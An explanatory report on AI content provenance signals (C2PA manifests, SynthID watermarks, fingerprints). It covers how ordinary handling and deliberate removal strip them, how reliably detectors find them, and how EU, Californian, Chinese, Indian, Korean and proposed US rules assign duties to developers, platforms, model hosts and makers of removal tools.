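# Can Rules on Tool Makers Stop AI Provenance Signals from Being Removed?

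## What are AI provenance signals, and how are they lost?

An AI provenance signal is information attached to or embedded in content that shows an AI system made or altered it. Images, video, audio and text can all carry one. Some signals are visible, like a logo in the corner of a picture, while others are readable only by software. OpenAI has put signed provenance data in its generated images since 2024. By late 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and ByteDance were marking their output too, partly because the European Union and other jurisdictions now require it.

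The signals help only if they are still present when someone checks for them, and many ordinary things people do with a picture remove them. People usually call this loss stripping, whether or not it is intentional.

### What travels with one picture

Provenance signals come in four kinds: visible labels, signed metadata, imperceptible watermarks, and fingerprints or logs that the provider keeps on its own servers. One picture can have all four. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for an image of a flooded high street and later posts it online. OpenAI's model generates the image, and the company adds two signals before the user downloads the file. OpenAI's help page lists both as standard for ChatGPT images. One is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that is embedded in the pixels. The other is a Content Credential, a signed record stored in the file alongside the pixels. OpenAI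 has to add the watermark first because the signed record includes a digest of the finished image.

A visible label appears only if the user wants it. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page suggested asking for one in the prompt. Since August 2026, Google has let Gemini users switch off the logo on their images, videos and music, though Android Authority reported that SynthID and the metadata stay. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* notes an exception for countries where visible marks are compulsory. A visible label reaches viewers who would never run a check, but it proves very little because anyone can crop it off or paste the same logo onto a photograph.

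Signed metadata can prove the most. If the record on the flood picture is intact, a viewer can tell which company signed it, which actions that company recorded, and that the image has not changed since. The record does not prove that the company's statements are true. According to C2PA's (2025) white paper on its own standard, the guarantee is only that the record is well formed, has not been tampered with, and was signed by someone on a known trust list.

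A watermark carries less information. Finding SynthID in the flood picture is evidence that an OpenAI tool processed it, but doesn't show whether the tool created the whole scene or retouched a photograph the user had uploaded. The viewer also needs the right detector. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini currently recognises SynthID only in content from Google's own tools, although other companies have adopted the technique. A viewer who gives Gemini the flood picture will therefore get no SynthID match, even if the watermark is intact.

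Fingerprints and logs are records that the provider keeps outside the file, so nobody can strip them from it. A fingerprint is a condensed description of the content that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the content, so the provider can match a copy to it later. A log is a verbatim record, which suits text better than pictures. A match shows that the content, or something close to it, came from that provider's system. Both methods work only while the provider keeps the records and answers queries. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the voluntary EU Code, treats fingerprints and logs as an optional extra that is insufficient alone, and requires limited retention periods to protect privacy.

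Fewer provenance signals are available for text, because a passage in a chat window has no file to hold metadata. That leaves a watermark, which is a pattern in the choice of words, and any log the provider keeps.

### Inside a C2PA manifest

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of more than 300 organisations and individuals, maintains the open standard behind Content Credentials. Both the group and the standard are called C2PA. A Content Credential, technically known as a manifest, consists of assertions, a claim and a signature.

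Assertions are statements about the file. The standard defines 20 types, of which two are compulsory. An actions assertion records what the signer did, such as "created" or "edited". A hard binding ties the manifest to the content by means of a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from the data and that changes completely if the data change at all. The technical specification from C2PA sets out how the parts fit together, which in simplified form goes like this:

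1. The software computes a hash of the file, leaving out the space that the manifest will occupy, and stores the result in the hard binding.
2. It writes the remaining assertions and computes a hash of each.
3. It lists those hashes in the claim, along with the name of the software.
4. It signs the claim with the company's private key and, where possible, adds a time-stamp from an independent authority.

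A checking program works back through the same chain. It tests the signature against the company's certificate, compares the assertions with the hashes in the claim, and then compares the image with the hash in the hard binding. If someone changes a pixel, the last comparison fails. If they also replace the stored image hash to match the new pixels, the assertion no longer matches the claim. Rewriting the claim would then invalidate the signature, which they cannot redo without the private key.

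All of this protects against alteration but not deletion. The manifest contains a hash of the image, but the image doesn't depend on the manifest. A PNG file consists of separate blocks, called chunks, and a viewer needs only a header, the pixel data and an end marker to display an ordinary picture. The forum question *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?* describes a single user's observation that an OpenAI image with valid credentials appeared to have only those basic chunks left after it was uploaded back into ChatGPT. The file still opened normally. Because C2PA is an opt-in standard, a checking program has no reason to report an error when a file lacks a manifest.

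C2PA offers a way to recover a manifest that has been separated from its picture. The signer can store a copy in an online repository, and software can then use a watermark or fingerprint to find it. This works only if the copy exists, the watermark or fingerprint survives, and the viewer's software checks the repository. Gemini, for example, does not support manifests stored outside the file.

### Three ways to lose a signal

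When the user uploads the flood picture to a social platform, the platform makes smaller, more compressed copies for different screens. The manifest will probably not reach the viewer's phone, even though nobody is trying to hide anything. C2PA acknowledges in its white paper that platforms that don't support the standard routinely remove or corrupt credentials in this way. Copying the old manifest to the smaller image would not be enough, because that image no longer matches the hash. The platform would have to sign a new manifest declaring the change.

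This is incidental loss, and it takes many forms. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) mentions uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots. A manifest without a time-stamp also stops being valid when the signing certificate expires. Watermarks survive ordinary handling better, though heavy cropping or compression can make them undetectable.

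Deliberate removal with ordinary software uses many of the same operations. A user who wants the flood picture to pass as a news photograph can take a screenshot to remove the manifest and crop out any visible logo. The resulting file looks no different from one made innocently. A more determined user can photograph the screen. The EBU (2026), the association of European public-service broadcasters, saw Google's detector miss one such photograph of a Google-generated image. Camera and screenshot software have so many legitimate uses that it is hard to see what a rule against removal could require of their makers.

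Tools built specifically to remove provenance signals are a narrower target for regulation. The EBU notes that internet users have created tools said to remove SynthID watermarks, and United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points to open-source programs for stripping C2PA metadata. Deleting a C2PA manifest takes only a few lines of code. Removing a watermark is much harder because the tool must alter the pixels enough to defeat the detector without visibly spoiling the picture.

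The EU Code also uses a purpose test. Its signatories promise not to offer or advertise tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" the markings. This test looks workable for watermark removers but is harder to apply to tools that delete metadata. A photographer may have good reason to delete location data before publishing a picture, and a program that does this by clearing all metadata will also delete the manifest.

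### Who could be made responsible

Every stage of the picture's route depends on software. A rule could apply to at least six kinds of tool maker, and some have much more control than others.

| Tool maker | Part in the picture's history | Control over the signals |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model that produces the pixels | Can build a watermark into generation, so that apps using the model inherit it |
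| App provider | Runs the model for users and writes the finished file | Can sign a manifest, add a visible label, and keep fingerprints or logs |
| Editing software | Opens, changes and re-saves the file | Can carry the old manifest forward and sign a new one, or drop it |
| Model host | Offers models for download, and may never handle the picture | Can choose which models to carry and on what conditions |
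| Social platform | Re-encodes the picture and shows it to viewers | Can preserve the manifest, or read it and display a label |
| Author of a removal tool | Supplies software for deleting or defeating signals | Can withdraw the tool, though not the copies that others already have |

The flood picture is an easy case because OpenAI both developed the model and provides the app. When different companies fill these roles, marking can have gaps, and two customers using the same model can receive differently marked output. OpenAI says that watermark coverage for its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud varies by model and type of content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that its text watermark works through partner clouds, but Content Credentials appear only where the platform offers Claude's file-generation features.

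A model host may never handle the pictures made with the models it hosts. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a picture may be generated on a private computer, with no company involved to add a signal before the file is saved.

### What a missing signal means

A viewer who doubts the flood picture can upload it to OpenAI's public checker, which looks for C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. If the checker finds no supported signal, the picture could be a real photograph of a real flood. It could also be an OpenAI image that lost its signals before reaching the viewer, an OpenAI image made before the company began marking its images, or an image from another company's generator. OpenAI therefore draws no conclusion from a blank result, and Anthropic takes the same position for Claude.

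Google makes a bolder claim on its help page, telling users that if the detector finds no SynthID watermark, Google AI did not create or edit the image. This cannot be right as a general rule, and the EBU's photograph of a screen is a counterexample. Google admits on the same page that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations, and that very simple images or very small edits may not carry one.

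A detector can also miss a mark that nobody has disturbed, as OpenAI warns about textGrain, its text watermark. The company tested it with 500 prompts translated into the EU's official languages and the detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate. It detected 69.0% of watermarked text in Spanish, the best case, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. (It then strengthened the watermark for the weaker languages.) If a collection of passages were half human writing and half ChatGPT text with the watermark on, a passage with no detected mark would still have a 24% chance of being ChatGPT's at the Spanish rate (0.31 ÷ (0.31 + 0.99)) and a 37% chance at the Romanian rate. Both figures understate the chance that such a passage is AI-generated, because a real collection would also contain text from models with other watermarks or none.

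### Removal and forgery

Removal hides the origin of AI content, while forgery adds a false signal. United Nations University calls these attacks scrubbing and spoofing. A forger might put an AI mark on a genuine photograph of a flood to discredit it, or give a synthetic image credentials that make it look like a real photograph.

Signed metadata is easy to remove but hard to forge. A forger without OpenAI's private key cannot produce OpenAI's signature, and a manifest from an unrecognised signer may fail validation. This protection depends on keeping the key secret. The EU Code requires secure key handling but makes an exception for software that runs on the user's own machine, where it may be impossible.

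Watermarks are harder to remove than metadata, but detecting one does not by itself show who put it there. United Nations University cites a study presented in 2024 in which ETH Zurich researchers queried watermarked language models and learned enough about the pattern both to strip it from AI text and to add it to human writing. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for under $50 in query costs. These results concern text watermarks of that period and may not apply to images.

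A mark can mislead without being forged. A user can upload a real photograph of a flood to an AI tool, ask for a trivial correction, and receive a file with an authentic mark. The mark would be accurate, because the tool did process the picture, but a viewer might wrongly take it to mean that the flood never happened.

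## What do the rules require of tool makers?

Lawmakers have given tool makers five kinds of duty. Developers must mark their output in a way that is hard to undo. Companies that handle marked content must preserve the marks. Suppliers must not offer removal tools. Developers that license a model must make sure their customers keep the marking switched on. Sites that host models for download must refuse those that don't mark their output. No jurisdiction imposes all five duties. California comes closest, with all but the ban on removal tools.

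### The laws and their status

The main EU rule is Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which has applied to new generative AI systems since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. That grace period is now over.

Two further documents give more detail on the Act's rules. The EU Code came out on 10 June, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) followed on 20 July. The guidelines are a non-binding interpretation of the Act, and the Code binds only the companies that sign it. The Commission says the Code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act.

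*EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that regulators are likely to ask companies that don't sign the Code for a detailed comparison of their own measures with the Code's. Signing is not a safe harbour, since regulators can still investigate what a signatory does in practice.

California has amended its law twice. The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), usually called SB 942, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. In October 2025, AB 853 moved that to 2 August 2026, the same start date as the EU's rules, and added duties for online platforms, model hosts and camera makers. SB 1000 then rewrote much of the original act. CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that tracks state bills, reports that SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026. It took effect immediately, so the 2024 wording applied for only about eight weeks.

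SB 1000 removed three provisions of the 2024 text: the threshold of one million monthly users, the duty to offer users a visible label, and the rule that a developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer disables marking. It left AB 853's sections on platforms, hosts and cameras unchanged. It also blocks any lawsuit filed under the old wording unless the same conduct violates the new wording.

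China's rules have been in force since 1 September 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an unofficial English text in a database of AI laws, covers explicit labels, which people can perceive, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file data.

Under India's amended IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, a service that lets people create synthetic content must label that content and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a service runs on generative AI and to label the output. The Act does not specify how hard a label must be to remove, and it has no rule on removal tools.

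The United States has no federal equivalent. Three senators proposed one in the US Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2024), or COPIED Act, and reintroduced it in April 2025. The federal publications service GovInfo (2025) shows that the Senate sent the new bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced. The record, updated in February 2026, lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

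### Marks that are hard to remove

Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that their systems' outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking technology must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

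Much depends on what "technically feasible" means, because a provider could argue that no existing watermark survives a determined attacker. Covington, another law firm, quotes the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which define technically feasible solutions as those "capable of being implemented using currently available technology and methods". On that reading, a provider doesn't have to invent a better watermark, but it can't keep a weak one when a stronger one is available and affordable, so the standard rises as the technology improves. Faegre Drinker reports that under the final guidelines, cost alone doesn't exempt a provider, although it can count in an assessment of proportionality.

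The final guidelines also exempt some output from marking. Spelling corrections, light polishing and translations need no mark because they count as standard editing. Providers can omit the mark when business customers use the output only inside a closed environment with safeguards against misuse. Pictures, audio and video generated before 2 August 2026 are exempt, even if someone publishes them later.

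The EU Code applies the general standard by requiring signatories to mark images, video, audio and documents with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, since no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's criteria. For text outside a document, a watermark alone is enough. The Code exempts very short text but calls for a watermark in passages of more than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), even though detection may be unreliable at that length.

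Measure 3.3 of the Code, on robustness, treats accidents and attacks differently. For accidents, it firmly requires signatories to make their marking and detection robust to recompression, screenshots, changes of file format, cropping, rotation and resizing. They must also deal with the "analogue hole", where someone prints and scans a picture or films it on a screen. A signatory's system should be able to handle cases like the EBU's photograph of a screen, which Google's detector missed.

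The Code applies these tests to all the marks together. If the user who generated the flood picture takes a screenshot and the manifest is lost, the tool maker does not breach the Code as long as the watermark is still detectable.

The wording on attacks is looser. The European Commission's text requires signatories to ensure that resistance to removal, copying, regeneration and modification "is assessed". Signatories choose which attacks to consider, based on what is plausible for their kind of content, and measure success by whether the system can detect tampering with a mark. The measure's opening sentence does include attacks among the conditions under which marks should keep working, but only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art.

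The Code sets no maximum error rate for either case. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test against their own. A company whose watermark fails against a popular removal tool would therefore have a defence if it had tested for that kind of attack and could show that no better method was available.

California's wording sounds much stricter. SB 942 required a latent disclosure, which is a hidden signal giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. This disclosure had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". SB 1000 adds tampering, so the disclosure must now be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with".

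SB 1000 also moved the feasibility qualifier. In the 2024 text, feasibility limited how durable the disclosure had to be and how much information it had to carry, but the provider still had to include one. The qualifier now covers the whole duty, which begins with the words "To the extent it is technically feasible". A provider might therefore claim that it has no duty to include a mark if no available mark is extraordinarily difficult to remove. The better reading is that "to the extent" is a matter of degree, so the provider must come as close to the standard as current technology allows. If the courts agree, California's rule will be close to the EU's, although its language is more absolute.

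Senator Becker, who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, has acknowledged the gap between the standard and the technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000 while it was still a bill, includes his statement that some marking methods "aren't yet robust enough to withstand adversarial exploitation or certain kinds of transformations". The examples include file compression, added noise and conversion to another file type. These are routine operations, so on Becker's account some marks fell short of the 2024 standard even without a deliberate attack.

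In other respects SB 1000 made the marking duty wider. The old latent disclosure rule covered content that an AI system created. The new one also covers content it altered, unless the change was a "minor modification" such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the brightness. If a user uploads a real photograph of a flood and asks an AI tool to add a stranded car, the tool must mark the result. The disclosure must also state whether the system created or altered the content, which would help with the problem of genuine photographs that carry an AI mark after a small correction. With the user threshold gone, the duty reaches any developer whose generative system is publicly accessible in California, however small. (Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people are exempt until 2029.)

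China's requirement is weaker on this point. Service providers must put an implicit label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, so a screenshot removes the compulsory implicit label. The text published by AGORA has no general robustness standard, although providers must also follow China's mandatory national standards.

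The COPIED Act would require less than either California's or the EU's rules. Commercial suppliers of tools for creating synthetic content would have to give users the option to attach provenance information. If a user did so, the supplier would need "reasonable security measures" to ensure the information was "not easily removed, altered, or separated from the underlying content", but a user who wanted to deceive people could choose not to attach it.

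### Preserving marks that are already there

A user might take the flood picture from ChatGPT to a second AI tool, ask it to change the colour of the sky, and post the result. Either the second company or the social platform could then lose the manifest.

Measure 1.2 of the EU Code covers the second company. Signatories must "retain, and abstain from intentionally altering or removing, existing metadata markings" when their system turns marked content into new output. They must do this only as far as is technically feasible, and only for marks that the system can recognise through open standards. They may replace old metadata when needed to keep the information accurate, or remove it for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. A C2PA manifest describing the original sky would be out of date after the edit, so the second company could write a new one.

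This part of the Code protects only metadata. It contains no promise to leave another company's watermark intact, and a company without the detector may not know the watermark is there.

Platforms have more influence over what viewers see, and the rules differ most in what they require of platforms. The Code only "encourages" signatories that run a platform or search engine to preserve metadata, a word it uses only for voluntary measures. California's AB 853 will impose a legal duty from 1 January 2027. Large online platforms must not "knowingly strip any system provenance data or digital signature" from content that people upload, as far as this is technically feasible. The rule covers social media, file-sharing services, search engines and services that can message more than 100 people at once, if they have had more than two million unique monthly users over the past year. These platforms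 must also look for provenance data, tell users when the data reliably show that AI generated or substantially altered the content, and let them inspect the details.

Two definitions narrow the ban on stripping. "System provenance data" excludes anything that could reasonably identify a particular user, so a platform can still delete a photographer's home location. The data must also follow "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". A C2PA manifest should qualify, but a proprietary watermark with no published specification probably does not. A platform that compressed pictures until such a watermark became undetectable would therefore be unlikely to break this rule.

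"Knowingly" is harder to interpret. A platform that shrinks every upload isn't trying to remove manifests, but its engineers know that the software drops them. The law doesn't define the term, and a court could reasonably find that the engineers' knowledge is enough. AB 853 is more flexible on the separate duty to let users inspect the data. A platform can either link to a page that displays the data or provide a download with the data still attached.

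The COPIED Act has the strictest platform rule. It would forbid large platforms from removing or disabling provenance information, or separating it from the content so that users cannot access it. The ban lacks the qualifiers "knowingly" and "technically feasible", and its only exception is for research into the platform's own security. Ordinary re-encoding that discards manifests would seem to violate it. The bill would apply to platforms with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or 25 million monthly active users in at least three of the previous twelve months.

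China instead requires platforms to check for the marks. If a file's metadata contains an implicit label, the platform must add a conspicuous notice that the content is AI-generated. If there is no such label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the notice must say that it might be. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects traces of AI generation, the notice must say that the content is suspected of being AI-generated. In all three cases, the platform must also write its own name or code into the metadata. A picture that has lost its implicit label can therefore get a new one if the user declares it to be AI-generated or the platform detects traces of AI generation.

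### Tools made for removal

The last sentence of Measure 1.2 of the EU Code sets a purpose test for removal tools. Signatories promise not to place or make available on the market, promote or advertise "tools whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings" that providers add to AI content for transparency. "Machine-readable markings" covers watermarks as well as metadata, so this promise is wider than the duty to preserve existing marks.

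This test doesn't depend on how well the tool works or whether the buyer has an innocent reason for using it. A screenshot function can destroy a manifest every time and still fall outside the test. The Code doesn't specify whether circumvention must be a tool's only purpose, its main one, or one among several, or how to establish that purpose. Advertising would be the obvious evidence. An image editor with a button labelled "remove AI watermark" is a difficult case because the editor also has many other uses.

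Research tools are another difficulty because the Code allows exceptions for security audits and research in the parts of Measure 1.2 on preserving metadata and on terms of use, but not in the sentence on removal tools. It also encourages signatories to join red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to break watermarks. But a signatory that publishes its attack software for other researchers would have to argue that the software's purpose is measurement.

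A bigger limitation is that only signatories to the Code make this promise. This section of the Code is for providers of generative AI systems, though model developers and suppliers of marking technology may join voluntarily. A programmer who writes only removal software has no reason to sign and probably isn't eligible. For everyone outside the Code, the relevant rule is Article 50(2), which covers the marking of a provider's own output and doesn't mention removal tools. The Code nevertheless words the promise on removal tools with "will", the term it uses for measures that signatories must meet to comply with the Act. If the Code adds no obligations, it is hard to see which part of the Act this one comes from.

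Article 10 of China's labelling measures bans any organisation or individual from maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing the required labels, and from providing tools or services "for others to carry out the malicious conduct". Because the ban covers services, it also applies to someone who strips labels for paying customers without giving them any software.

The Chinese test depends on malice, while the EU's depends on the tool's purpose. A photographer who clears all metadata for privacy has probably not acted maliciously, and the author of the metadata cleaner has a similar defence. But the measures don't define "maliciously" or specify how much a supplier must know about its users' intentions. Article 9 of the measures also allows a user to ask for output without the visible label, and the provider may agree after explaining the user's responsibilities in the service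 agreement. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The article makes no such exception for the implicit label.

India's rule is narrower. A service that generates synthetic content must not enable users to modify, suppress or remove the content's label, metadata or identifier. This stops a company from building a removal feature into its own product. But the rule applies to intermediaries, the legal category for online services, and fits poorly with stand-alone programs that people download and run on their own computers.

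The COPIED Act would punish people for removing provenance signals only if they did so knowingly and "in furtherance of an unfair or deceptive act or practice" affecting commerce. Neither it nor California's law has a provision on supplying removal tools.

California's rules might still cover some removal tools indirectly. Software that removes a watermark by regenerating the image with a generative model could count as a generative AI system that alters content. If it is publicly accessible in the state, its developer would have to include a new latent disclosure in the output, even though the tool removes the old one. The developer might argue that the tool only removes noise, since SB 1000 lists "denoising" among minor modifications, though that entry may apply only to audio. Developers could make a similar argument in the EU, where the marking duty exempts systems that do not substantially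 alter the user's input, because a good watermark remover changes the image as little as possible.

### Licensees and other downstream users

An app company may switch off the marking that a developer built into its model, so California gives both of them responsibilities.

Under SB 942 the developer had to include a term in the contract requiring the customer to keep the marking capability. If the developer learned that a customer had modified the system so that it could no longer mark, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence. SB 1000 replaces this with a procedure that gives the customer a chance to fix the problem:

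1. The developer notifies each customer of its legal obligations when it grants the licence.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable customer has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the customer's authorisation or to send a notice of non-compliance.
3. A customer that receives a notice must restore compliance or stop using the system and making it available. It has 96 hours to tell the developer which it has done.
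4. If no report arrives, or the report shows that the customer did neither, the developer must inform the Attorney General.

A developer that chooses to send a notice may therefore have nothing to report for up to seven days after discovery, and the law sets no deadline for the report itself. The requirement for an "identifiable" customer matters most for open-weight models, where the developer may not know who its users are. The act also states that developers have no duty to monitor or investigate what their customers do, so a company that doesn't check may never make the discovery that starts the seven-day period.

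The EU Code relies on contract terms. Signatories must use their acceptable use policy, terms and conditions or documentation to ban customers and anyone else from intentionally removing metadata markings. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough. The ban doesn't cover watermarks. The Code states that signatories cannot guarantee compliance downstream, and they are not responsible if a third party ignores the terms. But the Act applies directly to an app company that provides its own generative system, and that company remains liable for unmarked output even if it relied on the developer's marking technology.

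### Sites that host models

Only California has a rule aimed at model hosts. From 1 January 2027, a website or app that lets Californians download the source code or weights of generative AI systems must not "knowingly make available" a system that does not place the required disclosures. The rule applies to hosts of any size, whether or not the download is free.

SB 1000 broadened the host's duty without changing its wording. That duty refers back to the developer's marking duty, which originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors. Most models on a hosting site would have fallen below that threshold. SB 1000 removed it, so a hobbyist's image model can now be subject to the marking rule, and a host that knows the model doesn't mark its output would have to take it down.

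China has a similar rule for app stores. When a store reviews an app, it must ask whether the app offers generative AI and, if so, check the developer's materials on labelling. The check applies to finished apps, not model files. The EU has no equivalent in Article 50(2) or the Code, which encourages model developers to build in watermarking but does not cover the sites that distribute their models.

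### Penalties

A company that breaches Article 50(2) can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaking the Code carries no separate fine. National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50(2) in most cases, but the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility where the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Large developers with their own chatbots will therefore usually deal with the AI Office.

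California's standard penalty is $5,000 per violation. State, city and county lawyers can sue, and recover their legal costs if they win. For developers, large platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices, each day counts as a new violation, so one continuing breach would cost about $1.8 million over a year. The law doesn't specify whether a thousand unmarked pictures on one day are one violation or a thousand. The daily rule doesn't cover model hosts and licensees, so it is less clear how a court would count their violations. The heaviest penalty, $50,000 per violation per day, is for a developer that falsely presents its system as assistive technology to gain the exemption.

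China's measures set no penalties of their own and leave regulators to apply other laws. An Indian service that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post. South Korea's law allows fines of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, though the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose them. The COPIED Act would have the Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce it, and would let copyright owners sue anyone who unlawfully removed provenance information from their work.

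| Who has the duty | What they must do | Penalty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** providers of generative AI systems | Mark output robustly, as far as technically feasible | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| **EU:** signatories of the Code | Preserve metadata, ban its removal in their terms, and not supply or promote removal tools | None under the Code itself | Signature |
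| **California:** developers | Include a latent disclosure that is extraordinarily difficult to remove; act on known breaches by licensees | $5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026; current wording from 30 September 2026 |
| **California:** licensees | After a notice, restore marking or stop using the system | $5,000 per violation | 30 September 2026 |
| **California:** large platforms | Not knowingly strip standard provenance data; show them to users | $5,000 per violation per day | 1 January 2027 |
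| **California:** model hosts | Not knowingly offer systems that don't mark | $5,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| **California:** makers of cameras and other recording devices | Offer a latent disclosure, switched on by default, in newly produced devices | $5,000 per violation per day | 1 January 2028 |
| **China:** AI services and platforms | Add labels; check uploads for them | Set by other laws | 1 September 2025 |
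| **China:** any organisation or individual | Not maliciously remove labels, or supply tools or services for doing so | Set by other laws | 1 September 2025 |
| **India:** services that create synthetic content | Add a label and permanent metadata; not enable their removal | Loss of protection from liability | 20 February 2026 |
| **South Korea:** AI companies | Tell users about generative AI and label its output | Up to 30 million won | 22 January 2026, with fines deferred |
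| **US (COPIED Act, proposed):** suppliers of creation tools | Offer provenance information that is not easily removed | Federal and state enforcement | Two years after enactment |
| **US (COPIED Act, proposed):** large platforms | Not remove provenance information or separate it from content | Federal and state enforcement; suits by copyright owners | Not enacted |

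## Do the signals survive screenshots, re-encoding and uploading?

Signed metadata rarely survives ordinary handling, but the better watermarks usually do. When journalists and researchers uploaded marked files to social platforms in October 2025 and September 2026, the platforms discarded most or all of the C2PA manifests, in some cases after apparently using them to label the post.

### Why the manifest goes and the watermark stays

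A screenshot program copies the colours on the display to a new file without opening the original picture file. The manifest is not on the display, so the new file does not contain it.

Changing the format usually has the same result. When someone converts the flood picture from PNG to JPEG, the converter decodes the file into pixels and encodes them again as a JPEG. Software that supports C2PA can sign a new manifest recording the conversion. Older software may copy the fields it recognises, such as the date, but drop the manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), points out that someone can also paste AI-generated pixels into another file without copying the record of where they came from.

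A watermark is embedded in an image's pixels, so copying the pixels also copies the watermark. The encoder makes many tiny changes across the picture, and the detector tests whether they form a pattern too strong to be chance. Compression weakens the pattern, and cropping removes part of it and shifts the rest, but the detector doesn't need every pixel to be intact. A watermark becomes gradually harder to detect as damage adds up, unlike a hash check, which fails after any change. Developers therefore report its survival as a percentage.

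Developers can also design watermarks to withstand particular kinds of damage. *Made to Measure* (2026), a paper on combining watermarks, mentions VINE, which is meant to withstand image editing, and VideoSeal, which targets video compression and geometric changes such as rotation. A watermark that survives one kind of processing may do badly on another.

### How often watermarks survive

The strongest figures come from Google DeepMind, which developed SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports that the detector found the watermark in 99.59% of marked pictures, averaged over a range of edits. Seven other schemes scored between 79.28% and 90.62% in the same test. Every scheme scored at least 95% on unedited pictures, so most of the gap comes from the edits.

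These averages can hide poor results on particular kinds of edit. One of the rival schemes scored 99.14% after colour changes but only 85.03% overall, so it must have scored much lower after some other kind of edit.

Cropping produces the most varied results. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security research, reports that a scheme called Stable Signature is still detectable more than 90% of the time after a crop that removes 90% of the picture. Meta's product did much worse in a test by two Reuters journalists (Vyas and Davis, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, 2026). They generated 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image model, and Meta's checker recognised all of them. When they cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their original size, the checker missed 22 of the 40 (55%). Meta replied that heavy cropping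 can destroy the signal.

A crop of that size is not unusual. For example, cropping a widescreen picture (16:9) to fill an upright phone screen (9:16) keeps only about 32% of it.

Laboratory scores may also not hold for the pictures people actually make. *Made to Measure* raises this problem and proposes testing each combination of watermarks on the user's own images before relying on it.

A clean screenshot affects a watermark roughly as resizing and then compressing the image would. Photographing the screen distorts the image more because it adds glare, an angle and the camera's own processing. The survey lists one scheme, StegaStamp, that can survive being printed and photographed, but Google's detector failed on the EBU's photograph of a screen.

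Young and colleagues warn that watermarking a file too many times also increases detection errors. EU and California marking rules cover AI tools that substantially alter a picture, so a flood picture that passes through three such tools could collect three watermarks. All three would have to fit within the same limits on visible distortion and false alarms.

### Recovering a lost manifest

Durable credentials combine the two kinds of signal. The signer puts an identifying number in the watermark and stores a copy of the manifest under that number. If a checking program finds no manifest in the file, it can read the number from the watermark, fetch the stored copy, and compare the hash in that copy with a new hash of the picture. The program can also use a fingerprint to find the stored copy, though less reliably.

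Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a file, and worked out how much the checker could conclude from each. They assumed that Microsoft had generated and signed the file online, with a manifest, a watermark and a stored fingerprint. Only 20 combinations justify high confidence. In 16 of those, the manifest is still attached and valid, so it doesn't need to be recovered. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the picture.

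A lost manifest can be recovered with high confidence only if the file's hash still matches, which excludes most everyday losses. The hash can match when a program has deleted the manifest and left the rest of the file alone. A screenshot or a platform's compressed copy contains different data, so its hash cannot match, and the study rates the recovery as low confidence even if the watermark is perfectly readable.

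It also recommends that public checkers consider showing only high-confidence results and keep the rest for forensic investigators. If every checker did this, durable credentials would do little to help someone viewing a re-encoded picture on a social platform. The caution is reasonable where a manifest contains detailed claims, because someone could add a stranded car to the flood picture without disturbing the watermark, and the recovered manifest would then describe a scene with no car.

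The caution is harder to justify for the simpler claim that an AI tool created or altered the picture, because later compression doesn't make that claim false. If the picture is a real photograph with a trivial AI edit, a recovered manifest could show the original and where the edit was. The study allows this, provided that checkers clearly separate weaker results from stronger ones.

Fingerprints give the weakest results. Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so the study recommends that a person review possible matches. For that review, the provider may need to store thumbnails as well as fingerprints, which costs more.

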